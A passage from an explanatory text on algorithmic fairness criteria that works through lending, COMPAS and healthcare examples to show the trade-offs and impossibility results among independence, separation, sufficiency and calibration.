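| Criminal justice (race) | 0.701 → 0.654 | 0.686 → 0.731 | 1.000 → 0.659 |
| Income (race) | 0.728 → 0.314 | 0.732 → 0.836 | 0.767 → 0.417 |
| Law school (race) | 0.543 → 0.060 | not tested | 0.528 → 0.007 |
| Benchmark collection (race) | 0.543 → 0.061 | 0.524 → 0.472 | 0.518 → 0.016 |
| Mathematics grades (sex) | 0.204 → 0.188 | 0.263 → 0.180 | 0.314 → 0.114 |
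| Healthcare (race) | 0.034 → 0.030 | 0.053 → 0.071 | 0.056 → 0.039 |
| Consumer credit (income band) | 0.038 → 0.047 | not tested | 0.053 → 0.049 |
| Farm loans (business type) | 0.005 → 0.047 | not tested | 0.073 → 0.177 |

The gap shrank in 15 of the 21 combinations and grew in six. The correction reduced the gap in 12 of the 14 combinations that started above 0.2, but in only three of the seven that started below 0.1. Narla's headline figures, which concern selection rates, follow a similar pattern. When the developer instead asked the software to equalise selection rates, the gap in those rates shrank in nine of 14 combinations with a large initial gap and grew in three of four where the rates were nearly equal to begin with.

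Gaps that shrank often remained large. Of the 14 combinations that started with a gap above 0.2, only four ended below 0.1. All four used the same law-school data, which appears in the table twice because the benchmark collection also includes it. The eight domains therefore come from seven independent sources.

Some of the failures come from how the study measured the gap. The criminal-justice test data had only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and these groups set the highest or lowest rates. Excluding them reduces the initial gap for gradient boosting from 1.000 to 0.296. The software also chose its thresholds on the same records that had trained the models. This is a particular problem for random forests, which fit their training records almost perfectly and so are far more accurate on them than on new people. When Narla chose the thresholds on separate records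 for the mathematics grades, equalising selection rates with a random forest reduced the gap in those rates from 0.235 to 0.007. With the original procedure, the gap had grown to 0.363.

Tomar measured how the correction affects accuracy on four prediction tasks from American census surveys, choosing the thresholds on separate validation records. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points for both the whole population and the worst-off subgroup by race and sex. Tomar calls this levelling down, because the correction equalises error rates by making the model worse for everyone. Part of the loss occurs because plain accuracy favours models that predict the more common outcome. Measured by the average of the true positive and true negative rates, the losses were 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-off subgroup.

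Correcting the model during training does not reliably avoid the problem. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah trained clinical models with penalties for differences in predictions between groups, including differences among patients with the same outcome. Across 25 combinations of database, medical outcome and sensitive attribute, the penalties worsened several measures of performance within almost every group.

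### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

The losses are harder to accept if unequal error rates are not a reliable sign of unfair treatment, as Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Error rates usually differ even when a model estimates everyone's risk accurately and the decision-maker holds everyone to the same standard, because these rates depend on how risk is spread within each group.

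Suppose the bank knows each applicant's true chance of repaying, given the available data, and lends to everyone with a chance of at least 50%.

| | A: 80% chance | A: 20% chance | B: 60% chance | B: 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 | 200 | 800 |
| Repay | 400 | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| Do not repay | 100 | 400 | 80 | 720 |
| Decision | loan | no loan | loan | no loan |

The true positive rate is 400/500 = 80% in group A and 120/200 = 60% in group B. The false positive rates are 20% and 10%. Yet the bank uses the same threshold for everyone, and its estimates are as accurate as the data allow.

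Equalising the true positive rates alone would require the bank to make individual decisions that are hard to defend. To raise B's rate to 80%, the bank would have to lend to 400 people who each have a 10% chance of repaying, and 360 of those loans would fail. To lower A's rate to 60%, it would have to refuse 125 people who each have an 80% chance of repaying.

The same threshold can produce different error rates even when the groups have equal base rates. Suppose half of group B repaid, as in group A, but the bank's data could divide B only into 500 people with a 60% chance of repaying and 500 with a 40% chance. The threshold would then give B a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%, against 80% and 20% in A. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. A threshold's fairness depends on the people at the margin, for whom a small change in risk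 would change the decision, but error rates also depend on people far from the margin.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the diabetes risk of about 15,000 American adults from age, body mass index and race, and applied a proposed rule of screening everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%. Among people without diabetes, the rule would screen 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of white Americans. Equalising these false positive rates would mean screening some white people at lower risk while not screening some Asian people at higher risk. Since screening mainly affects the person screened, neither group would gain anything to make up for this.

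They also proved that if the best threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1, then for almost every set of continuous risk distributions, no policy that makes the best decision for each person has equal false positive rates across groups. "Almost every" here means that exact equality would be a coincidence that tiny changes in the distributions would destroy. The theorem does not show that the gaps must be large, but it does count against rules that demand exact equality, such as a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required equal error rates from tools that assess defendants before trial.

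The argument assumes that a correct decision is worth the same for everyone. In an earlier version of the same paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) acknowledged that detaining a defendant might cost society more in one group than in another, which could justify different thresholds. The argument also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. If arrests overstate one group's reoffending, a single threshold on predicted arrests holds that group to a stricter standard.

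### When an auditor should expect a gap

An auditor who finds unequal error rates therefore needs to know whether the best possible model would have them too. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined six ways in which groups can differ and found that the best model is certain to satisfy separation in only one. In that case, the groups have different base rates, but people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features in every group, and the model does not use group membership. The earlier lending example with the financial record is of this kind, as long as the lender does not add an item that reveals the group.

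In the other five cases, more data and better training do not guarantee equal error rates. For example, a hospital might find that one group of patients is older, and that its model makes more errors on older patients in every group. Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to check whether such a difference explains the gap in error rates. The auditor weights each person in the whole population by the probability that someone with the same features belongs to the group in question. This gives the weighted population the same mix of features as that group. If the model performs equally well on both, the difference in features accounts for the original gap.

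A test of this method on American census data compared racial and ethnic groups. When the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, differences in features explained much of the variation in performance between groups. When it predicted who had public health insurance, differences in features generally did not explain the variation, and telling the model a person's group improved its predictions for almost every group. The relationship between the features and insurance coverage therefore differed between groups, and a model without group information did not account for this.

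The check can also make a bad model look acceptable. If the hospital's model does poorly on older patients because its training data included too few of them, the gap will still look like an effect of age in the weighted comparison. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting the weighted results alongside the ordinary ones and using knowledge about the causes to choose what to control for. If the data do not represent the population, both comparisons can mislead unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how people entered the sample.

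### Who bears the errors

Some people share the intuition that a gap can be fair. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most of whom said they were familiar with machine learning, to rate hypothetical models that detect cancer in two racial groups. When models trained separately on each group were equally accurate, participants preferred a combined model that was equally accurate for both. But when the separate models' accuracy differed by 10 percentage points, participants gave the highest average ratings to the combined model that preserved the difference.

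This is limited support for the objection, because the survey covered accuracy, not true and false positive rates. Participants also tended to rate a model that was 88% accurate for one group and 78% for the other above one that was 88% accurate for both, although the lower accuracy does not seem fairer to anyone. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original figures as a reference point.

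The main reply to the objection is that unequal errors burden people even when nobody intended them. In the example where half of each group repays, the bank refuses 20% of the people who would repay in group A and 40% in group B. This gap comes from the spread of risk in each group, which depends partly on what the bank knows. Better data might divide group B, like group A, into people with an 80% chance of repaying and people with a 20% chance, and the gap would disappear without any change in the applicants.

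Hardt and colleagues argue that the bank should bear the cost of this uncertainty because it can pay for better data and the applicants cannot. A bank that only maximises profit may decide that learning to assess a small group is too expensive, and so turn away creditworthy applicants from that group. If error rates must be equal, poor predictions for the group reduce the bank's profit.

This reply is persuasive when better data exist and the lender can afford them. It is weaker when the difference in risk would remain however much the decision-maker knew, or when the corrected decisions harm the people they are meant to help, as extra loans can when borrowers fail to repay them. Hardt and colleagues recommend investing in better features and more data first, and adjusting the decisions only when that is no longer an option.

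## Testing whether a prediction means the same in every group

A loan officer who sees a score of 0.6 wants it to mean the same thing regardless of the applicant's group. Three different conditions express this idea.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency of the score | People with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group |
| Calibration within groups | In every group, the outcome rate among people with a given score equals that score |
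| Equal predictive values | The decision has the same positive predictive value and the same false omission rate in every group |

Calibration within groups is stronger than sufficiency, but the difference is mostly in how scores are labelled. Suppose a tool grades borrowers from 1 to 10, and each grade has the same repayment rate in every group, such as 60% for grade 7. Replacing each grade with its repayment rate, so that 7 becomes 0.6, produces a calibrated score, as Barocas and colleagues prove. Without this relabelling, a high score may not mean a high chance of the outcome. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that 1 minus a person's true risk satisfies sufficiency, although it ranks people in reverse order of risk.

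Equal predictive values are sufficiency applied to the decision, which can fail even when the score is calibrated.

### Outcome rates by score and group

The auditor tests a score by tabulating the outcome rate for each score in each group. Suppose a new model gives each of the bank's 2,000 applicants one of three scores.

| Score | People in A | Repaid in A | People in B | Repaid in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
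| 0.9 | 500 | 450 (90%) | 0 | – |
| 0.6 | 0 | – | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| 0.1 | 500 | 50 (10%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |

In both groups, 10% of the people who score 0.1 repay, so the score satisfies sufficiency. The scores 0.9 and 0.6 each occur in only one group, so repayment rates can't be compared between groups there. Calibration can still be checked at these scores, and the repayment rates of 90% and 60% match them.

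The check has to be done separately for each group. If the bank gave all 2,000 applicants a score of 0.35, the score would be calibrated overall, because 700 of them repay, but it would be 15 points too low for group A and 15 points too high for group B.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019), in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, summarise such violations in a single number, the sufficiency gap:

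E|P(Y = 1 | S) − P(Y = 1 | S, G)|,

where E is the average over the population. For each person, it compares the outcome rate among everyone with the same score and the rate among those who also belong to the same group. The calibration gap is similar, but compares the group's rate with the score itself. Both gaps are 15 points when everyone scores 0.35.

The sufficiency gap can also be calculated for yes/no decisions. Under the bank's original decisions, 68% of the people selected repay overall, compared with 80% in group A and 50% in group B. Among those not selected, 12% repay overall, compared with 20% in group A and 5.9% in group B. The group rates differ from the overall rates by about 10 points on average.

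*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) instead subtracts one group's outcome rate from the other's at each score, and its summary measure keeps the sign of these differences. The sign shows which group the score underrates. However, if the score underrates group A at some levels and group B at others, the differences could cancel and leave the summary near zero.

Most real scores take hundreds of values, so auditors sort them into bins, such as tenths of the population. Narrow bins contain few people. If 20 people from each group fall into a bin where the true rate is 50% for both, the observed rates will differ by about 13 points on average by chance. The sufficiency gap adds up absolute differences, so these chance differences do not cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated score will appear to have a gap. The problem is worst for small groups and for scores that few members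 of a group receive.

Wide bins cause a different error. If the auditor puts all scores above 0.5 in the table into one bin, the repayment rates are 90% in group A and 60% in group B. This gap comes from the groups' different scores within the bin, but it looks like a serious violation. Comparing each group's repayment rate with its own average score avoids this mistake, since group A's 90% matches its average of 0.9 and group B's 60% matches its average of 0.6.

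The selective labels problem also prevents a lender from checking calibration below its threshold.

### Equal predictive values and the 60/10 rule

The bank's original decisions fail the test on both positive predictive values and false omission rates. If the applicants were a random sample, the standard errors of the two differences would be 3.3 and 2.0 points, so chance could not explain either difference.

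Decisions based on the calibrated score in the table also fail. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank lends to the 500 people in group A who score 0.9 and the 200 in group B who score 0.6. The positive predictive value is therefore 90% in group A and 60% in group B. In general, when a score is calibrated, a group's positive predictive value is the average score of the people selected from it. A shared threshold sets the same minimum score for both groups, but the average scores of those selected can still differ. Inframarginality therefore affects predictive values as well as error rates.

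The false omission rate is already 10% in both groups. The bank can equalise the predictive values at 60% by lending to 300 more people in group A, picked at random from the 500 who score 0.1. Thirty of the 300 repay. The bank now selects 800 people in A, of whom 480 repay, and its decisions in B stay the same.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 480 | 120 |
| False positives | 320 | 80 |
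| False negatives | 20 | 80 |
| True negatives | 180 | 720 |
| Positive predictive value | 480/800 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
| False omission rate | 20/200 = 10% | 80/800 = 10% |
| True positive rate | 480/500 = 96% | 120/200 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 320/500 = 64% | 80/800 = 10% |

This 60/10 rule satisfies sufficiency exactly, but its error rates differ widely between the groups. Someone who would repay is almost certain to get a loan in group A but has only a 60% chance in group B. Someone who would not repay is more than six times as likely to get one in group A as in group B.

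The bank could not choose how many people to select. If it selects a share x of a group, the group's base rate must equal 0.6x + 0.1(1 − x), so x is (base rate − 0.1)/0.5. The bank therefore had to select 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

If a repaid loan earns as much as a failed one loses, equality also cuts the bank's return on group A from 400 times the profit on one repaid loan to 160 times. The bank no longer holds everyone to the same standard either, because a person who scores 0.1 has a 60% chance of a loan in A and none in B. An auditor who saw only the decisions would still find that they mean the same thing in both groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues similarly warn that when a tool reports only "low", "medium" or "high" risk, its developer can make those categories calibrated by using different cutoffs for different groups.

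### Why ordinary training favours calibration

Developers often get approximate calibration within groups without trying. Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its average error on past records. Suppose that some members of a group score s but have an outcome rate of p. The average squared error of their scores is

(s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term comes from uncertainty that the model cannot remove without telling these people apart, but changing their score from s to p eliminates the first term. Training therefore tends to correct miscalibration, as long as the model can change that group's scores without making other scores worse.

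Liu and colleagues turned this idea into a bound. They compared a trained score with the best possible score, which is each person's probability of a positive outcome given both features and group. The best score is calibrated within groups, since people who each have a probability of s will have an outcome rate of s on average. If L is the average loss of the trained score and L* that of the best score, then both the sufficiency gap and the calibration gap are at most

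4√((L − L*)/κ).

The constant κ depends on the loss function and is 1 for squared error. The theorem also covers logistic loss, the standard choice for yes/no outcomes. For a single group with a share q of the population, the limit is 2√((L − L*)/(qκ)), so the guarantee is weaker for small groups. With squared error and an excess loss of 0.0025, the limit is 20 points for the whole population but 50 points for a group with a 4% share.

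These limits are loose. With squared error, the excess loss equals the average squared distance between the trained score and the best one. The calibration gap is at most the average distance between them. Here that distance is at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

A small excess loss is not guaranteed either. Liu and colleagues name three conditions for ordinary training to produce calibration: the model must be flexible enough, there must be enough training records, and the features must roughly reveal each person's group. Even then, they constructed cases in which no learning method could make the gaps shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of records, so halving a gap takes four times as much data. For a small group, the gap depends roughly on the number of records from that group.

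One experiment used logistic regressions to predict which of 48,842 American adults earned more than $50,000. In every tenth of the scores, the 95% confidence intervals for the outcome rates of men and women overlapped, as did those for Black and white people, even when the model did not use sex or race. This overlap is fairly weak evidence that scores mean the same in each group, because the intervals are wide wherever a group has few people. In a second, more informative experiment, the sufficiency gap by race fell towards zero as the number of training records grew to 10,000, while the separation gap did not shrink. Removing features made the sufficiency gap larger, as the theory predicts.

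Barocas and colleagues got a similar result with a different kind of model, a random forest trained on census data from California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for both sexes and for the three largest racial groups.

Developers therefore have to do little extra to satisfy sufficiency. Liu and colleagues conclude that it is an appropriate fairness standard only where one would expect ordinary training with enough data to be fair.

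### Recalibration by group

The COMPAS risk score ignores sex, although women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. As a result, the same score can mean a different risk for women than for men. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5, and this two-point difference persisted across the scale. Rounding cannot explain a difference this large, because sorting accurate risk estimates into ten grades can shift the groups relative to each other by at most one grade.

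Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women to avoid this error. A developer who already has a score can instead recalibrate it for each group. In one common method, Platt scaling, the developer takes records with known outcomes and fits the curve

new score = 1/(1 + e^(−(a + bs))),

where s is the old score. Estimating a and b separately for men and women gives each sex its own conversion from old scores to probabilities. The method needs enough records from each group, and anyone who uses the new score must know which group a person belongs to. It also adds no information about individuals. As long as b is positive, everyone keeps the same rank within their group.

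Recalibration helps women in the COMPAS example, but it can hurt a disadvantaged group. Suppose that among applicants who score 0.55, 70% repay in group A and 40% in group B. Recalibration changes their scores to 0.7 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank then stops lending to these group B applicants, including the 40% who would have repaid.

### Averages that hide differences

A score can be perfectly calibrated because it ignores most of what the decision-maker knows. Suppose the bank's applicants live in two districts. The north has 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, and 60% of each group there repay. The south has 200 from A and 800 from B, and 10% of each group there repay. The bank scores everyone in the north 0.6 and everyone in the south 0.1. This score is calibrated in both groups, and with a threshold of 0.5 it produces the same counts as the 60/10 rule.

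Now suppose the bank also holds income and credit records. It could use them to identify 100 of the 800 people from group B in the south who each have a 70% chance of repaying, while only 10 of the other 700 will repay. If it uses the district alone, the bank rejects all 100, although 70 of them would have repaid. It loses some profit, but it can cite a calibrated score to justify rejecting most of group B.

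Corbett-Davies and colleagues compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods regardless of their finances. They add that a developer can unintentionally produce the same effect by leaving out important features.

Rating everyone in a group at the group's average risk can also protect a favoured group. In an example from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), an algorithm uses prior arrests and other information to sort Black defendants into those with a 10%, 20% or 40% chance of reoffending. If it ignores this information for white defendants and rates them all at their average of 20%, the score is still calibrated. A judge who detains only people rated at 40% will detain no white defendants, however risky some of them are.

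An auditor cannot tell from scores and outcomes alone whether a developer has done this. The auditor also needs the features, to check whether they would distinguish between people with the same score. The objection shows that calibration does not guarantee fair treatment, but calibration could still be necessary for fairness, as the philosopher Brian Hedden argues.

One remedy is to require calibration in many more groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues call this multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). The developer specifies a large collection of subgroups, which may overlap, such as those defined by combinations of four features. In each subgroup, the average true probability among people with a given score must be within a small tolerance of that score. The definition exempts very small sets of people, whose rates nobody could estimate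 reliably.

The algorithm searches for a subgroup and a score that violate this condition, sets those people's scores to their actual outcome rate, and searches again. With a tolerance of 5 points, it would find that people from group B in the south with good credit records have a score of 0.1 although 70% of them repay, and would raise their scores to 0.7. The other 700 people from group B in the south would still have a score of 0.1, but only 1.4% of them repay, so it would lower their scores.

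The process must end because each correction makes the scores more accurate. Shifting the scores of a share m of the population by a distance d, so that their average matches the true one, reduces the mean squared distance from the true probabilities by md². If everyone starts with a score of 0.5, this mean squared distance is at most 0.25. Each correction that shifts the scores of at least 1% of people by at least 5 percentage points reduces it by at least 0.000025, so there can be at most 10,000 such corrections. For the same reason, a developer can apply the method to an existing model without making it less accurate by this measure.

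The algorithm has to estimate the rates from a sample. Because each search depends on the results of earlier ones, the algorithm can fit chance patterns in the data, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used techniques from privacy research to prevent this. They also proved that finding a violation in a complex collection of subgroups can be as hard as some difficult problems in machine learning. Multicalibration protects only subgroups that the recorded features can identify, so the bank's district averages will pass if it never collects income or credit records.

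### Calibration to the wrong outcome

Calibration can also mislead when the model predicts a poor stand-in for what matters. The best-known case is an algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra-care programmes for people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

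The algorithm predicted future medical costs without using race, and it was close to calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to have medical costs of $5,147 a year, compared with $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Obermeyer and colleagues then ran the same test with health as the outcome, and the score failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. They simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

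The cause was that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poverty can still make care harder to reach, and distrust or discrimination can reduce the care people seek and receive. An accurate forecast of costs therefore understated how ill Black patients were. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is easy to measure and the model predicted it well.

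Doctors did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

To find out how much the choice of outcome mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same features, again without race. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated highest.

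| Outcome the model predicted | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost almost doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The programme was meant to find ill patients, and the new model did this better, though it was somewhat worse at finding expensive ones.

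The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tried predicting an index that combined health and cost, keeping the rest of the method the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

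## Which pairs of criteria can hold at once

In the COMPAS dispute of 2016, each side tested a different criterion on the same defendants. COMPAS scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. An outcome of 1 here means a new arrest, which is bad, and a false positive is someone rated higher-risk who had no new arrest in that time.

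| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher-risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low-risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low-risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share rated higher-risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |
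| False omission rate | 35.0% | 28.8% |

ProPublica objected to the gap in false positives and also to the gap in false negatives, since COMPAS had rated white defendants who reoffended as low-risk far more often than Black defendants who reoffended. Northpointe analysed the same data and rejected the conclusion of racial bias in a statement that its successor, equivant, still publishes as *Response to ProPublica*. Northpointe based its defence on the positive predictive values, which were 63% and 59% for the two groups.

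The choice of cutoff does not explain the disagreement. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated for both races and had similar positive predictive values at every cutoff from 4 upwards, but that its error rates differed between the races across all cutoffs.

Northpointe's defence was also incomplete. The positive predictive values differ by 3.8 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, which is just within what chance could produce. The false omission rates differ by 6.1 points with a standard error of 1.7, which chance is very unlikely to produce. At ProPublica's cutoff, a low-risk rating was less reliable for Black defendants, so the ratings met at most one of the two conditions for sufficiency.

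A better tool could not have satisfied both sides unless it made no mistakes. Darlington had already found in 1971 that versions of these criteria conflict in educational testing. For yes/no outcomes and groups with different base rates, neither of them 0% or 100%, the position is:

| Pair | Decisions that satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | Only those unrelated to the outcome, such as a lottery |
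| Independence and sufficiency | None |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only those that are always right or always wrong |

### Independence and separation

Let t be the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. A group with base rate p has a selection rate of

pt + (1 − p)f = f + p(t − f),

because the rule selects a share t of the group's positives and a share f of its negatives. Under separation, t and f are the same in both groups. Subtracting one selection rate from the other then gives

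selection gap = (p_A − p_B)(t − f).

For the bank's original decisions this is 30 points times (0.8 − 0.2), or 18 points, which is the gap between 50% and 32%.

Independence requires the gap to be zero. Since the base rates differ, t must equal f, so the rule selects people who will repay and people who will not at the same rate. A lottery that gives everyone a 40% chance of a loan has this property. In group A it selects 200 of the 500 people who will repay and 200 of the 500 who will not, and in group B it selects 80 of 200 and 320 of 800. Lending to everyone and lending to nobody are the extreme cases, with chances of 100% and 0%.

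The argument extends to scores because it applies at every threshold. If a score satisfies both criteria, the share of people who score above any level is the same among positives and negatives, so the score carries no information about the outcome. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends this to the representations that some developers use to remove group information. If a representation has the same distribution in both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome, it is useless for predicting that outcome.

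By this formula, if COMPAS had made errors at the same rates for Black defendants as it did for white defendants, the share rated higher-risk would have been 3.5 percentage points larger among Black defendants than among white defendants. The actual gap was 24 points, so most of it depended on unequal error rates.

This conflict depends on there being only two outcomes. Suppose the bank distinguishes between borrowers who repay in full, in part and not at all, and selects 80%, 50% and 20% of them respectively, regardless of group.

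| | Full repayment | Partial repayment | No repayment | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the outcome selected | 80% | 50% | 20% | |
| Group A | 40% of people | 20% of people | 40% of people | 50% |
| Group B | 20% of people | 60% of people | 20% of people | 50% |

Independence and separation both hold in this example, even though the outcomes have different distributions in the two groups and the decisions are informative. Group A has more people at both extremes of the outcome, and the effects on its selection rate cancel. This takes a coincidence in the numbers, but it shows that the result for yes/no outcomes does not apply to every prediction problem.

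### Independence and sufficiency

Let r be a group's selection rate, v its positive predictive value and w its false omission rate. Everyone in the group is either selected or not, so the group's base rate is

p = rv + (1 − r)w.

Independence requires a decision rule to give positive predictions at the same rate in both groups. Sufficiency requires people who receive the same prediction to have the same rate of positive outcomes in both groups. A group's base rate, its overall rate of positive outcomes, is the average of the outcome rates for each prediction, weighted by how often the group receives that prediction. If both criteria hold, these rates and weights are the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If the base rates differ, no decision rule can satisfy both criteria.

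The conflict between independence and sufficiency is the strictest of the three, because neither a perfect predictor nor a lottery satisfies both criteria. A perfect predictor violates independence, as the bank's example showed. A lottery violates sufficiency, because the people selected from each group repay at that group's base rate, as do the people turned away, and the base rates differ between groups.

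A group's base rate is the average of its outcome rates at each score, weighted by the share of the group that receives that score. If two groups have the same outcome rate at each score (sufficiency) and the same distribution of scores (independence), they must also have the same base rate. Ordinary training tends to produce scores that are nearly calibrated within groups, so these scores will probably violate independence when base rates differ.

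### Separation and sufficiency

The last conflict is easiest to see with odds, the ratio of positives to negatives. The odds of repayment are 1 to 1 in group A and 1 to 4 in group B. Among the people a rule selects, the odds are

odds among those selected = odds in the group × t/f.

Under the bank's original rule t/f is 4, so the odds of repayment among borrowers are 4 to 1 in group A and 1 to 1 in group B, which correspond to positive predictive values of 80% and 50%. Any rule with the same error rates in both groups multiplies each group's overall odds of repayment by the same factor, so the odds among borrowers stay four times as high in group A as in group B. The predictive values can be equal only if everyone selected repays (f = 0) or nobody selected does (t = 0).

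Among the people the rule rejects, the odds are the group's odds times (1 − t)/(1 − f). By the same reasoning, the false omission rates can be equal only if t = 1 or f = 1. Both requirements are therefore met only when t = 1 and f = 0, which makes the rule perfect, or when t = 0 and f = 1, which makes it wrong about everyone. The second rule is just as informative as the first, since reversing every decision would make it perfect.

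Chouldechova's version of the result concerns equal positive predictive values without equal false omission rates. It starts from the number of false positives. If a share PPV of the people selected are true positives, then

false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

A group of N people has pN × TPR true positives, where TPR is the true positive rate, and (1 − p)N actual negatives. Dividing the false positives by the actual negatives gives the false positive rate:

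FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Suppose the bank wants the positive predictive value and the true positive rate both to be 60% in each group. The formula then determines each group's false positive rate from its base rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 300 of 500 | 120 of 200 |
| People selected | 500 | 200 |
| False positives | 200 | 80 |
| Actual negatives | 500 | 800 |
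| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The bank can choose which error rate will differ. If it fixes the positive predictive value at 60% and the false positive rate at 10% in both groups, the true positive rate has to be 15% in group A and 60% in group B.

Because this version requires less than full sufficiency, it has more exceptions. Suppose a lender approves 60% of the people who would repay in each group and nobody else. The error rates are equal and the positive predictive value is 100% in both groups, although the lender's predictions are far from perfect. The false omission rates still differ, at 29% in group A and 9% in group B.

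Across all defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS data, the positive predictive value was 61% and the true positive rate was 63%. If both values had applied to each race, the formula shows that the different base rates would have produced false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%, so a large gap would have remained even with equal positive predictive values and true positive rates. This does not mean that the gap is harmless or that these are the right quantities to equalize.

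Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates could affect sentences. Suppose a court adds a fixed amount of time to the sentences of defendants rated higher-risk. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences equals the added time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the added time were ten months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would receive sentences about two months longer on average than white defendants who would not.

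The base rates in this calculation are uncertain. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its data set had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affected the error rates, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome. If the error rates are held fixed, correcting the base rate would reduce the overall positive predictive value from 61% to about 52%. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the predictive values in the table are probably too high.

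### Calibrated scores and the Kleinberg theorem

A court or bank that uses scores might hope to avoid these conflicts by relaxing separation. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that a considerable relaxation does not help. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within groups
- balance for the positive class, meaning that people with outcome 1 have the same average score in every group
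- balance for the negative class, meaning the same for people with outcome 0

The two balance conditions are weaker than separation because they require only equal average scores, not equal score distributions. Even so, all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

In the bank's population, calibration means that 70% of the people in group A who score 0.7 repay, so their scores add up to the number of them who repay. The same is true at every other score and in group B, so each group's scores add up to the number of its members who repay. That number is 500 in group A and 200 in group B.

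Now let m₁ be the average score of people who repay and m₀ the average score of people who do not. By the balance conditions, both are the same in the two groups. Dividing each group's total score by 1,000 gives

0.5m₁ + 0.5m₀ = 0.5 in group A,

0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀ = 0.2 in group B.

From the first equation, m₁ = 1 − m₀. Substituting this into the second gives 0.6m₀ = 0, so m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, these averages require everyone who repays to score 1 and everyone else to score 0, which means the score predicts repayment perfectly.

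The calibrated score from the previous section, which gave people 0.9, 0.6 or 0.1, shows what happens otherwise.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who repay | 0.82 | 0.40 |
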